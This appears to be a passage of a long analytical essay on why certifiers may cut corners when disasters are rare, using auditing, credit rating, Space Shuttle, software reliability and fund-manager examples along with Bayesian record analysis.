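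McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, derived a similar condition for auditors. In their model, an auditor finds out whether a client is sound, and an unsound client may offer a bribe for a clean report. Nobody investigates unless the client later fails, and an auditor found to have given a false report must leave the industry. The smallest bribe a reputable auditor would accept equals the chance that the client fails multiplied by the present value of the auditor's future fees. As in the example, honesty depends on the value of future business and the probability of losing it. Their auditor always knows whether the client is sound and may sell a false report, whereas a lax certifier can save money by not finding out.

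### Why rare disasters call for more patience

If both risks were ten times smaller, 0.01% for the careful certifier and 0.1% for the lax one, with everything else unchanged, the break-even discount rate would also fall by a factor of ten, to about 0.7% a year. That is lower than the rate almost any business uses. The table gives the value of each business in millions of dollars, counting a year's discount rate as 20 times the rate per certificate.

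| Discount rate per year | Careful (0.1% risk) | Lax (1% risk) | Careful (0.01% risk) | Lax (0.1% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 24.1 | 38.6 | 85.9 |
| 10% | 16.8 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 50.3 |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, being careful is the better policy when disasters are fairly common, but being lax is worth more than twice as much when they are rare. Lower risk makes a careful business last longer, but most of the extra years are so far away that they add little to its present value. Even a business that could never have a disaster would be worth only about $40 million. When disasters are rare, the extra risk from each shortcut falls to 0.09 percentage points, so skimping on one certificate costs the owner about $35,000 on average and saves $200,000.

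If disasters become a tenth as frequent but ten times as harmful, the average harm to the public stays the same. The certifier can still lose only its business, however, so its expected cost from taking a shortcut falls from about $257,000 to about $35,000. Concern for reputation is therefore weakest where disasters are very rare and very large, which is where people would most like to rely on a certifier.

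Owners may also have reason to look only a few years ahead. At the original risks and with no discounting, an owner who plans to leave after five years can expect to earn about $19 million by being lax and $9.5 million by being careful. Anyone who will leave within about 17 years can expect to earn more by being lax. The prospect of selling the business would add little incentive to be careful, because a buyer who sees two identical records has no reason to pay more for the careful certifier.

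The result depends heavily on how much laxity saves. If laxity raised profits by only 10%, the break-even rate would be 178% a year, and almost no owner would be tempted to be lax. If it doubled profits, the rate would be 16%. If it raised them tenfold, in line with the increase in risk, the rate would be zero, and even an infinitely patient owner would gain nothing by being careful. So the argument is strongest for trades where thorough checking uses up most of the fee.

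Competition can push a trade in that direction. If rivals forced the fee in the example down from $400,000 to $350,000, the careful certifier's profit would halve to $50,000, while the lax one's would fall only to $250,000. The ratio m would rise from three to five, and the break-even rate would drop from 7% to 2.5%. McLennan and Park conclude that reputable auditors stay honest only if something keeps competitors from eroding their higher fees. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz argue similarly in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* that banks gamble more readily when competition makes their future profits less valuable.

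Other sources of income have the opposite effect. Suppose both certifiers also earned $100,000 per certificate from unrelated work that a disaster would also end. Profits would then be $200,000 and $400,000, and the break-even rate would rise to 16%. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) found a similar effect in a model of credit rating agencies, which grade the safety of debts. Concern for reputation kept an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income came from something other than rating complex products. If those ratings were its main business, the agency was sure to inflate them once its reputation was good enough.

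### Where the comparison with fund managers fails

The market price of a mimic's options limits his probability of ruin, but nothing similar limits a certifier's probability of disaster. A skipped weld test may have been redundant, in which case skipping it saves money and endangers nobody, or it may have been the only check that could find a common fault. A shrewd certifier might skip only the checks that seldom find anything.

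The argument about certifiers cannot be a theorem like Foster and Young's, because whether a lax certifier does better than a careful one depends on the size of the two risks, the cost of the work and the owner's patience. These would have to be estimated separately for each trade. A lax certifier does have an easier record to copy than a mimic, who must produce particular returns month after month. The certifier only needs nothing to go wrong, which is the most likely outcome anyway.

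A disaster requires a real fault, a certifier who misses it, and an event that turns the fault into harm. The risks in the example could arise if one product in ten had a dangerous fault, a careful certifier found nine in ten of those faults, a lax one found none, and one in ten of the missed faults eventually caused a disaster while the rest never hurt anyone.

The steel in American submarines is a real example of a fault without a trigger. Elaine Thomas was director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made castings for submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she falsified test results for 32 years, on steel destined for 30 submarines. Like Sapa, the foundry tested its own products. The tests were meant to show that the steel would survive events such as a collision,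 which few submarines ever experience. Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results* reported no allegation that any hull had failed. The metallurgist preparing to replace Thomas noticed suspicious results in 2017 and alerted the company.

Even when harm occurs, investigators have to trace it back to the certificate. NASA lost two climate satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, when their rockets' nose cones failed to separate. Fortune (2019) reports that NASA blames Sapa's aluminium and says it cannot retest every component it buys. Sapa disputes that its metal caused the failures, and the settlement did not decide the question. The losses did not quickly expose the false certificates, and Sapa's laboratory supervisor went on altering results until September 2015, more than six years after the first launch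 failed.

If only half of all disasters are traced back to the certifier, its incentives are the same as if disasters were half as common, and the break-even rate in the original example falls from 7% to 3.5%. The chance of exposure without a disaster strengthens the incentive to be careful, because it mainly threatens lax certifiers. In the version with rarer disasters, a chance of nearly 9% a year that a colleague, customer or regulator exposed the lax certifier would make carefulness worthwhile at a discount rate of 5%. The Thomas and Sapa frauds lasted 32 and 19 years, but the longest frauds attract the most attention, so they are a poor guide to the usual chance of exposure.

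Evidence from auditing suggests that poor work often produces no visible error. Doxey and colleagues cite inspection data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator. From August 2004 to July 2021, the Board found 4,412 deficient audits, but its inspections led to only 233 restatements (formal corrections to a company's published accounts), or about one for every 19 deficient audits. Doxey and colleagues take this as a sign that serious errors are uncommon, since the regulator mostly inspects risky audits. An auditor who cuts corners could also take comfort from it, because most deficient audits lead to no correction.

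Nobody knows how many errors in audited accounts stay hidden. Doxey and colleagues report that the share of audited accounts that companies later had to restate for serious errors fell from about 8.5% in 2005 to between 1% and 2% recently, but they acknowledge that these figures count accounts as correct if the errors never come to light. They also discuss an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who studied Arthur Andersen's former clients because those companies faced unusual scrutiny after the firm collapsed. The results suggested that 41% of companies had been materially misstating their accounts. That estimate covers the years before the 2002 reforms and may not apply to later ones, but it shows how far a count of known failures might understate the total.

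A certifier's failure can also harm people who did not choose the certifier. Investors who choose a mimic lose their own money when his fund crashes, so they at least have a reason to ask questions beforehand, but a submarine's crew does not choose the foundry's metallurgist. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that product-safety testing works fairly well even though manufacturers pay for it, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, and they demand safety. He adds that much of the risk from the most advanced AI falls on outsiders who never agreed to bear it. Defond and Zhang (2025), in *Audit failures*, see a similar conflict in auditing, where managers hire and fire the auditors who monitor them.

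The same problem appears in the break-even formula, which leaves out the number of people a disaster would harm. The certifier compares what it saves with the business it might lose. If the fees, costs and risks were the same, a boiler that could injure one person would give it the same incentives as a chemical plant that could poison a town. In practice, a larger disaster would probably draw a more thorough investigation, which gives the certifier some extra reason to be careful.

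Finally, a lax certifier and a careful one give different verdicts even when neither has had a disaster. With one faulty product in ten, the careful certifier in the example would reject about nine of every 100 products, and the lax one would reject none. At Thomas's foundry the difference would have been much larger, because about half the steel it produced for the Navy had falsified results. Unlike a mimic's returns, a certifier's refusals could show that it is lax, if it publishes them and outsiders know roughly how many to expect.

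### Certifiers who believe their own verdicts

The calculation so far describes a cynical certifier, who knows the risks and weighs them against the money. Thomas was harder to classify. She knew that the recorded numbers were false but seems to have believed that the steel was good enough. The Navy required some tests at −100 °F (about −73 °C), and according to Fox News she told investigators that she had sometimes changed failing results to passes because she thought this was "stupid". Her lawyer said that she was not motivated by greed. The judge called her offense "a crime of pride and ego" and said she had acted as though she knew better than the people who set the standards.

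A certifier may persuade itself that an expensive test adds nothing, drop the test, and sincerely report that the product is safe, without falsifying anything. The public is in as much danger as if the certifier had not believed its own report.

The break-even formula shows why patience does not protect against this. A certifier that wrongly believes skipping the test adds no risk will put the lax risk at 0.1%, the same as the careful risk. The break-even rate is then negative, so the certifier will skip the test however much it values the future. In the original example, the same is true of any owner who believes the lax risk is below 0.3%. At a discount rate of 5%, a much smaller mistake is enough. The true lax risk is 1%, and an owner who puts it below 0.8% will conclude that skipping the test is more profitable.

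Experience may not correct the mistake. A lax certifier has an 82% chance of getting through its first year without a disaster, and its staff may treat each quiet year as proof that the test was unnecessary. Thomas had 32 quiet years. Her lawyer said the Navy's later testing did not suggest that any submarine's structure was compromised, but the Navy still spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts and the risk to its submarines.

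Self-deception also weakens the threat of punishment. Doubling the penalty for a disaster doubles the penalty that a cynic who knows the odds expects from a shortcut, but it doesn't affect a certifier that believes the shortcut adds no risk and so expects no penalty from it.

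## What a clean record proves, and what a disaster proves

Most people who rely on a certifier cannot find out whether its staff believe their own reports, but they can look at its track record. The record provides some evidence, because a lax certifier is more likely than a careful one to have had a disaster by now. Probability theory offers a way to measure how strong that evidence is.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record suggests that a certifier is careful rather than lax. For a clean record, it is the probability that a careful certifier would have such a record, divided by the probability that a lax one would. A record with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way. Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds they considered reasonable before seeing the record by this ratio. Someone who thinks a certifier is three times as likely to be careful as lax, and then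 sees evidence with a ratio of 2, should think it six times as likely.

### What years without a disaster are worth

In the illustrative model, each certificate carries a 0.1% chance of disaster if the certifier is careful and a 1% chance if it is lax. One certificate without a disaster therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, in favour of "careful". If disasters are independent, the ratio for n certificates without a disaster is (0.999/0.99)ⁿ. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation with both risks ten times smaller.

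| Certificates without a disaster | Ratio for "careful" | Lax certifiers with such a record | Ratio, rarer disasters | Lax certifiers with such a record, rarer disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 82% | 1.02 | 98% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 37% | 1.09 | 90% |
| 331 | 20 | 3.6% | 1.35 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 8,500 | 0.004% | 2.5 | 37% |

Suppose there are 1,000 certifiers, of which 100 are lax. After each has issued 100 certificates over five years, about 814 careful ones and 37 lax ones still have clean records. Lax certifiers were one in ten of the original group but are about one in 23 of those with clean records. A clean record therefore lowers the probability that a certifier is lax, but a client who worried about lax certifiers before still has some reason to worry.

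A client who wants a ratio of 20 to 1 has to wait for 331 certificates, which takes more than 16 years at 20 a year. With the rarer disasters, the client has to wait for about 3,330 certificates, which takes about 166 years.

A lax certifier has only a 3.6% chance of issuing 331 certificates without a disaster. Half of all lax certifiers would have had one by their 69th certificate, when a clean record still favours "careful" by less than 2 to 1. The public will therefore usually learn that a certifier is lax from the disaster rather than from the lack of a convincing record beforehand.

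Whatever the exact risks, a careful certifier's chance of a clean record cannot exceed 100%. A clean record can therefore be 20 times as likely from a careful certifier as from a lax one only if the lax certifier had at most a 5% chance of producing it. By the time a clean record is such strong evidence of care, at least 19 in 20 lax certifiers have already had a disaster.

### Proving that a risk is small

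A client may care less about whether a certifier is careful or lax than about how dangerous its certified products are. Statisticians can estimate an upper limit on that danger with the rule of three. If nothing has failed in n trials, the risk per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At a risk of 3/n, n trials would pass without a failure only about one time in 20.

After 100 certificates without a disaster, the rule of three puts the risk below 3%, so the lax certifier's 1% is still possible. To show by its record alone that its risk is below 0.1%, a certifier would need about 3,000 certificates without a disaster, or 150 years of work.

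In the early 1990s, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument about programs that people's lives depend on. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for some time without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, a certifier with 100 clean certificates has a 50% chance of keeping the next 100 clean and a 9% chance of keeping the next 1,000 clean.

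Few people start with no opinion. An engineer who knows how a boiler works would reasonably start out more confident than someone with none, but the extra confidence comes from knowledge of the boiler, and the certifier's clean record has added little to it. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

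Very strict safety targets can take impractically long to test. Suppose software that controls an aircraft may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and they say that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies. Even after that wait, one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

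Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how failure rates fall as programmers repair faults. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

Systems that are used slowly but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected test time at the same standard falls to about 16 months. Testers also have to know the right answer for each input, which often takes longer than running the test. Still, a laboratory that can test decades' worth of use in a year doesn't have to rely on its track record alone, so the argument about hidden tail risk applies less strongly to it.

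### Twenty-four flights of the Space Shuttle

Before each Space Shuttle launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review to decide whether the Shuttle was fit to fly, so in effect it certified its own spacecraft. NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a Shuttle when Challenger broke apart on the 25th, in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

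The 24 flights could hardly settle the disagreement. The chance of completing them all without a loss was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the clean record favoured the managers by only 1.27 to 1. By the rule of three, it was also consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 8 per flight.

A loss on any given flight is 1,000 times more probable if the risk is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000. After the loss of Challenger, the whole record, including the earlier clean flights, favoured the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 by nearly 800 to 1. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

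Feynman thought the evidence had been there earlier for anyone who looked beyond the count of successful flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights of other rockets, 121 had failed, though NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew. On several earlier Shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case it had eroded a third of the way into a ring. Rings in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and Feynman answered that a bridge has no safety factor left if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load.

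He also found that the reviews had gradually become less strict, because people argued that NASA had flown with the same risk before and nothing had happened. A self-deceived certifier makes the same mistake about a skipped test. Some of the people who made it at NASA had the evidence of erosion in front of them.

### How little one disaster can prove

The Challenger disaster was decisive evidence because the two estimates of the risk differed a thousandfold. In the illustrative model, the careful and lax certifiers' risks differ only tenfold, so a disaster is much weaker evidence.

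Suppose again that one certifier in ten is lax and that together they issue 10,000 certificates. The careful ones issue 9,000, of which about nine lead to disasters. The lax ones issue 1,000, of which about ten do. Someone who hears of a disaster and concludes that the certifier was lax will therefore be wrong nearly half the time. The disaster multiplies the odds that the certifier was lax by 10, but those odds started at 1 to 9, so they rise only to about 10 to 9.

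How strongly a disaster suggests that a certifier is lax depends heavily on how common laxity is. If half of all certifiers are lax, a certifier that has had a disaster has a 91% chance of being lax. If only one in 100 is lax, the chance is 9%. Investigators rarely know the true share, and news of a disaster probably makes laxity seem more common.

A long clean record before the disaster counts in the certifier's favour. If the disaster follows 99 certificates without one, the likelihood ratio favouring "lax" falls from 10 to about 4. If one certifier in ten is lax, the probability that this one is lax then falls from 53% to 31%. About 254 clean certificates would offset the disaster entirely and return the probability to its initial 10%. If the first disaster left the probability at 53%, a second would raise it to 92%, but a certifier ruined by the first would issue no more certificates.

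Investigators can learn more from the kind of fault than from the disaster itself. Suppose a boiler burst because of a crack that a careful inspector would miss only one time in 100, while a lax inspector, who never looks, would always miss it. If 10% of inspectors are lax, the probability that this one is lax is now 92%. If no inspection could have found the crack, the disaster is no evidence of laxness. The inspector would lose his reputation in both cases if the public looked only at the explosion.

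### Shared causes, changing products and missing failures

All of these calculations treat each certificate as a separate trial. That is often wrong, and the error usually makes a clean record look more informative than it is.

Suppose 100 certificates cover five batches of 20 products, and all the products in a batch have a valve from the same factory. If only the valve can cause a disaster, the record contains five trials rather than 100. With the same risks applied to each batch, the record's likelihood ratio is 1.05 instead of 2.5. The shared cause can also be the event that exposes the fault. If an inspector has certified 200 bridges and there has been no earthquake since, the record contains no evidence about how the bridges stand up to earthquakes.

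One popular way to make software safer is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the computer take a vote among them. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption at very low failure rates. Testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, and those joint failures are too rare to observe.

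Products also change, so a clean record with last decade's boilers is only partial evidence about this year's. The certifier's staff and methods may have changed too. As a rough illustration, suppose every certificate loses 10% of its value as evidence each year. A certifier that issues 20 a year then never has more than the equivalent of 200 fresh certificates, so its clean record can never favour "careful" over "lax" by more than about 6 to 1. If the loss is 20% a year, the limit is 2.5 to 1. Butler and Finelli note that a program whose failure rate changes over time needs even more testing than one whose rate is constant.

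Finally, some failures never enter the record. If investigators trace only half of all disasters to the certifier, a client needs about 664 clean certificates, instead of 331, to reach a ratio of 20 to 1. The bias is worse if lax certifiers' failures are harder to trace, which is plausible because careful certifiers keep better files. If all of a careful certifier's disasters become known but only one in ten of a lax certifier's, both have a visible risk of 0.1% per certificate, and neither a clean record nor a disaster would help a client tell them apart.

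Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, studies a related problem, where clients want to know how often professionals catch their AI tools' errors. A missed error counts against the professional only if somebody can prove it, so the recorded success rate is too high. Bauer shows that a statistician who knows how often missed errors come to light can correct the record, and that the estimate improves with more cases. He adds that a corrected record still doesn't give anyone a reason to be careful. And for most certifiers, nobody knows what share of failures goes unrecorded.

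People can also keep failures out of a record by redefining failure. Feynman describes how NASA treated cracks in the turbine blades of the Shuttle's main engines. The American aviation regulator counted a cracked blade as a failure, and NASA's original rule let a part fly for half as long as two samples had run without failing. As cracks appeared, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found cracks in one engine. Officials defended this by pointing to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without any, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Some eventually argued that only a complete break counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

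### How good a fund manager's record has to be

A client judging a certifier by its clean record has to guess how likely a lax certifier was to produce it. Investors judging a fund manager are better off, because market prices limit an unskilled manager's chance of matching a skilled one's record. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this limit to work out how good a manager's record must be before investors should believe in his skill. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) explains the method in detail ("alpha" in finance is excess return that comes from skill).

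Whatever risks he hides, a manager without skill will on average turn a dollar into no more than the benchmark would. If his fund had more than a 5% chance of growing to 20 times the benchmark, those cases alone would raise its average above the benchmark's, because the fund cannot fall below zero in the other cases to offset them. So the chance is at most 5%. This is an example of Markov's inequality, which limits the chance of reaching any multiple of the benchmark to one divided by that multiple.

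To test for skill, an analyst subtracts the return on safe assets, removes the part of the fund's return that follows the market, and compounds what is left. The analyst can claim skill at a significance level of p, meaning that an unskilled manager would pass with a probability of at most p, only if the result is at least 1/p. At the usual 5% level, the fund must have grown twentyfold relative to its benchmark. A manager who beats the benchmark by 10% a year needs 31 years to do that, and one who beats it by 4% needs 76.

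Any lower bar would let too many mimics through, though this one seems unreasonably strict. A mimic who wants to multiply his fund by 20 over a chosen number of years can choose options that give him exactly a one-in-20 chance of success. Foster and colleagues invented a Piggyback Fund that follows the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by selling options that would bankrupt it if the buyers exercised them. The t-test that analysts ordinarily use put the chance that the fund's excess return was luck at less than 0.001%. The new test put it at 14%, so investors should not have been convinced.

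The Piggyback Fund's returns look odd on a graph, so an alert analyst might have caught it anyway. A subtler mimic adds about 0.33% a month, with some random variation to make the returns look natural. His fund lasts 25 years on average before it goes bankrupt. A t-test on 25 years of its returns would show a highly significant excess return of about 4% a year. The new test gives a p-value of 37%, which is the mimic's chance of lasting that long. So 25 years of excellent returns are about as good evidence that a manager isn't such a mimic as 100 clean certificates are that a certifier isn't lax.

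Many skilled managers will fail this test too. Foster and colleagues reduce the problem by calculating what the record would have been with borrowed money, which magnifies small, steady gains until they compound past the threshold. If returns follow the pattern that finance textbooks assume, the chance that the t-test would detect skill and the new test would miss it is less than 30% at the 1% significance level. A certifier's record can't be adjusted this way, because a clean record contains no gains to magnify.

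The date of the test also matters. One fund in the paper borrowed to double its exposure to the market from 1926 to June 1968, then bet against the market on the same scale until 2010. On average its returns did not follow the market, so adjusting for market risk removed nothing from them. By mid-1968 the fund had grown 226-fold, and an analyst who judged it at its best moment would have wrongly concluded that its manager had skill. Investors therefore have to choose the test date in advance. Anyone who hears about a certifier's record only when the certifier chooses to advertise it has a similar problem.

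A record is also weaker evidence when it was chosen as the best of many. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, did extremely well from 1976 to 2010, and under the version of the test with borrowing, an unskilled manager would have about a 0.1% chance of doing as well. But Foster and colleagues picked Berkshire because it was famous for its returns. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected probability is 47.5%, which is not significant. Clients who look for the certifier with the longest clean record are also picking the best of many. Out of 100 lax certifiers in the illustrative model, three or four would reach 331 certificates without a disaster, and clients comparing records would find them near the top of the list.

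A companion paper, *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Foster and Young, 2012), assumes more about the returns. It assumes that an unskilled manager's next excess return averages zero whatever has happened before. The fund that reversed its bet in 1968 breaks that assumption once an analyst adjusts its returns for market risk. Before the crash, neither version of the test can tell a mimic from the skilled manager he copies, but the test does limit how often mimics will pass. A client could set a similar limit for certifiers only by knowing the lax ones' risk. If that risk were 1% per certificate, 299 clean certificates would be enough for the 5% level, but at 0.1% it would take nearly 3,000, and no market price shows which figure is right.

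### Passing a test of forecasts without knowing anything

A certifier could give the public more to check by publishing probabilities instead of a verdict of "safe". People could then compare the stated risks with what happened, including minor failures. But an expert who knows nothing can do well in such comparisons.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, imagine a tester, Alice, and a forecaster, Bob, who each day gives the probability of an event such as rain. A simple test would compare Bob's average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. Bob can pass without knowing anything about the weather. On the first day he says 50%. After that he says 100% if his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% if they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast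 is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

Alice could catch this trick by checking whether it rained on the days when Bob was certain. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that improving the test in this way cannot solve the problem. Suppose the test uses only the forecasts Bob has made and the weather so far, and almost never rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then Bob can choose his forecasts partly at random in a way that will almost certainly pass, no matter what the weather does and however long Alice collects data.

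Bob is better off than a mimic, who always runs some risk of ruin. He is also better off than a lax certifier, who cannot keep a cracked boiler from bursting by what he says about it. The theorem matters for certifiers only where clients judge them by how well their stated probabilities match events.

This result also depends on two conditions that clients may be able to change. Bob must know in advance how Alice will test him, and Alice must be unwilling to rule out any theory of the weather, however strange. Olszewski and Sandroni (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, had already found that a tester who mildly restricts which theories are allowed can expose false experts with a limited amount of data. People who understand boilers can rule out many theories about why they burst.

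Alice can also demand a complete theory from Bob at the start, rather than just a daily forecast. The theory must include statements such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after", and she can use these to judge the theory even if tomorrow is dry. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test for complete theories that rarely rejects the truth and that an ignorant expert cannot reliably pass. A client could similarly ask a certifier to write down, before it examines anything, which results would make it refuse a certificate.

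## What clients and the public do with identical records

Clients could ask a certifier to write down its grounds for refusal in advance, or study which products it rejects. Most do neither and simply compare prices among several certifiers with clean records.

### How careful certifiers get driven out

If a price war cut the fee in the illustrative model from $400,000 to $250,000, the careful certifier would lose $50,000 on every certificate, while the lax one would still make $150,000. The careful certifier also refuses about nine products in every 100, so a manufacturer with a doubtful product has a reason to go elsewhere. Foster and Young similarly warned that unskilled fund managers may drive out skilled ones if the skilled managers cannot find something besides their track records to set them apart.

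Buyers' suspicion can do the same damage without a price war. Suppose buyers know how many certifiers are lax but not which ones. As before, one product in ten has a dangerous fault, and an unexamined product has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster costs buyers $100 million, an unexamined product carries an expected loss of $1 million, and a certificate is worth the amount by which it reduces that loss.

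| Share of certifiers that are lax | Certified products with a dangerous fault | Most that a certificate is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | $890,000 |
| 10% | 2.1% | $790,000 |
| 50% | 5.8% | $420,000 |
| 65% | 7.1% | $290,000 |
| 80% | 8.4% | $160,000 |
| 100% | 10% | nothing |

Buyers will pay the $400,000 fee until slightly more than half of the certifiers are lax. At about 64%, they will no longer pay even the $300,000 that careful work costs, and careful certifiers start to leave. Each departure lowers the value of the remaining certificates, until the lax certifiers can't sell theirs either. Real buyers see clean records everywhere, so they would probably underestimate the number of lax certifiers, which would keep the fee up and careful certifiers in business for longer.

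The law can also prevent the collapse by making people buy certificates they don't believe. Credit rating agencies are the best-studied example. *Credit Rating Industry*, a research survey by Jeon and Lovo (2013), describes how American regulators began writing ratings into their rules for banks in the 1930s and later did the same for brokers, money market funds and insurers. A company that wants to sell bonds to these investors needs a good rating whether or not anyone trusts the rating. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy therefore argued that the agencies mainly sell "regulatory licenses".

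Kisgen and Strahan, whose work Jeon and Lovo describe, tested this using a 2003 decision by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to give a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, the official status that made its ratings count for regulation. Interest rates on the bonds it rated then responded to the change, most strongly around the grade below which regulations restrict investors, although the agency's analysts had presumably not become any better at their work.

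California requires drivers to have their cars' emissions inspected, and many drivers would presumably rather have a pass than a thorough inspection. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts*, an article in the Journal of Law and Economics, reports that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. A firm's failure rate across all its customers also affected demand. These customers could tell how strict a firm was, and they favored lenient firms.

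### Learning only from breakdowns

The lemons argument leaves out the certifier's fear of losing its good name. In economists' models, how well that fear keeps quality up depends on how customers learn about quality. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) models a firm whose product is either good or bad. From time to time a shock, such as a new technology, makes the old product obsolete, and its replacement is good only if the firm was investing in quality when the shock came. Customers can see neither the quality nor the investment. The firm's reputation is the probability customers assign to the product being good, and the price they pay equals that probability.

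In the version most like certification, customers learn only from breakdowns, and only bad products break down. One breakdown reduces the firm's reputation to zero. A firm with a high reputation keeps investing because it has the most to lose, and its reputation rises with every year without a breakdown. A firm below some reputation cutoff has too little to protect, so it stops investing.

The cutoff depends partly on what customers expect. They pay more when they believe a firm is investing in quality, which makes the investment profitable, and less when they believe it is cutting corners, which makes the investment unprofitable. Either belief can therefore prove correct over a range of cutoffs.

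Even a firm with a perfect reputation will invest only if

λ/(r + λ + μ) × μ(1 − c)/r > c.

Here c is the yearly cost of investing as a share of the highest possible price, r is the interest rate, λ is the number of shocks per year, and μ is how many times a year a bad product breaks down. The left-hand side is what a year's investment is worth to the firm, and it shrinks towards zero as breakdowns become rarer.

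Suppose investing costs half of the highest price, the interest rate is 5%, and a shock comes every five years on average. If a bad product breaks down once in five years, a year of investment is worth 89% of the highest price, well above its cost of 50%. If it breaks down once in 50 years, investment is worth only 15%, and the firm gives up on quality. Investment stops being worthwhile when breakdowns are rarer than one in 12 years. The rates of one in five years and one in 50 are about how often a lax certifier has a disaster in the two versions of the illustrative model.

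Careful certifiers have disasters too, which weakens the most trusted certifiers' incentive to stay careful. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when good products sometimes break down, firms with near-perfect reputations stop investing in quality because bad news hardly changes their customers' minds. In the illustrative model, where lax certifiers are ten times as likely to have a disaster, a disaster lowers the public's confidence that a certifier is careful from 50% to 9%, but only from 99.9% to 99%.

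Better information doesn't always help. If customers also hear about breakthroughs, a firm can rebuild a ruined reputation, so it has less reason to protect a good one. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that in some cases the extra news stops all investment.

### Building a good name and then spending it

In the model by Mathis and colleagues, as Jeon and Lovo explain it, a rating agency is either committed to the truth or an opportunist, and investors cannot tell which. The more they trust it, the more it can charge for a high rating, but it earns nothing from a low one because the issuer then drops the project. An opportunist may refuse some bad products while investors are still unsure about it. Once its reputation is good enough, it stops refusing them and inflates its ratings, unless it has enough other income.

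*Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) uses a similar model, which helps explain why an agency with a good reputation is so tempted to pass bad products. Suppose half of all products are bad and an opportunistic agency passes half of the bad ones, while an honest agency passes none. If investors are 50% sure that an agency is honest and it refuses to rate a product, they become 67% sure. If they were already 95% sure, they become 97% sure, so a trusted agency gains almost nothing from another refusal. It also loses less when a product it has passed fails. If all bad products and a fifth of good ones fail, one failure lowers investors' confidence from 50% to 22%, but only from 95% to 84%.

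In these models an opportunist collects its fee immediately but loses reputation for a false rating only if the product fails. If bad products failed less often, lying would therefore put its reputation at less risk for the same fee. *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, includes the probability of default among the factors that change the value of an agency's reputation over time. Mathis and colleagues found that, other things being equal, the share of securities backed by risky "subprime" mortgages that received the top rating, AAA, rose over an eight-year period before the 2008 financial crisis. This is some evidence for their model, though an honest agency that forecast house prices badly might have given the same ratings.

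When failures are rare, an agency that isn't sure of its own findings can also have a reason not to report them. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which an agency wants to seem well informed. When default is very unlikely, it ignores a worrying sign and issues the rating that will probably turn out to be right. An inspector who hears a faint noise in a boiler has a similar reason not to mention it, because the boiler will most likely be fine and he would look foolish for raising the alarm.

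In Camanho and colleagues' model, competition usually makes agencies laxer. It gives them a reason to stay ahead of their rivals, since a lax agency could lose its clients to an honest one. But it also divides the market, which usually has a stronger effect because each agency then has less future business to protect.

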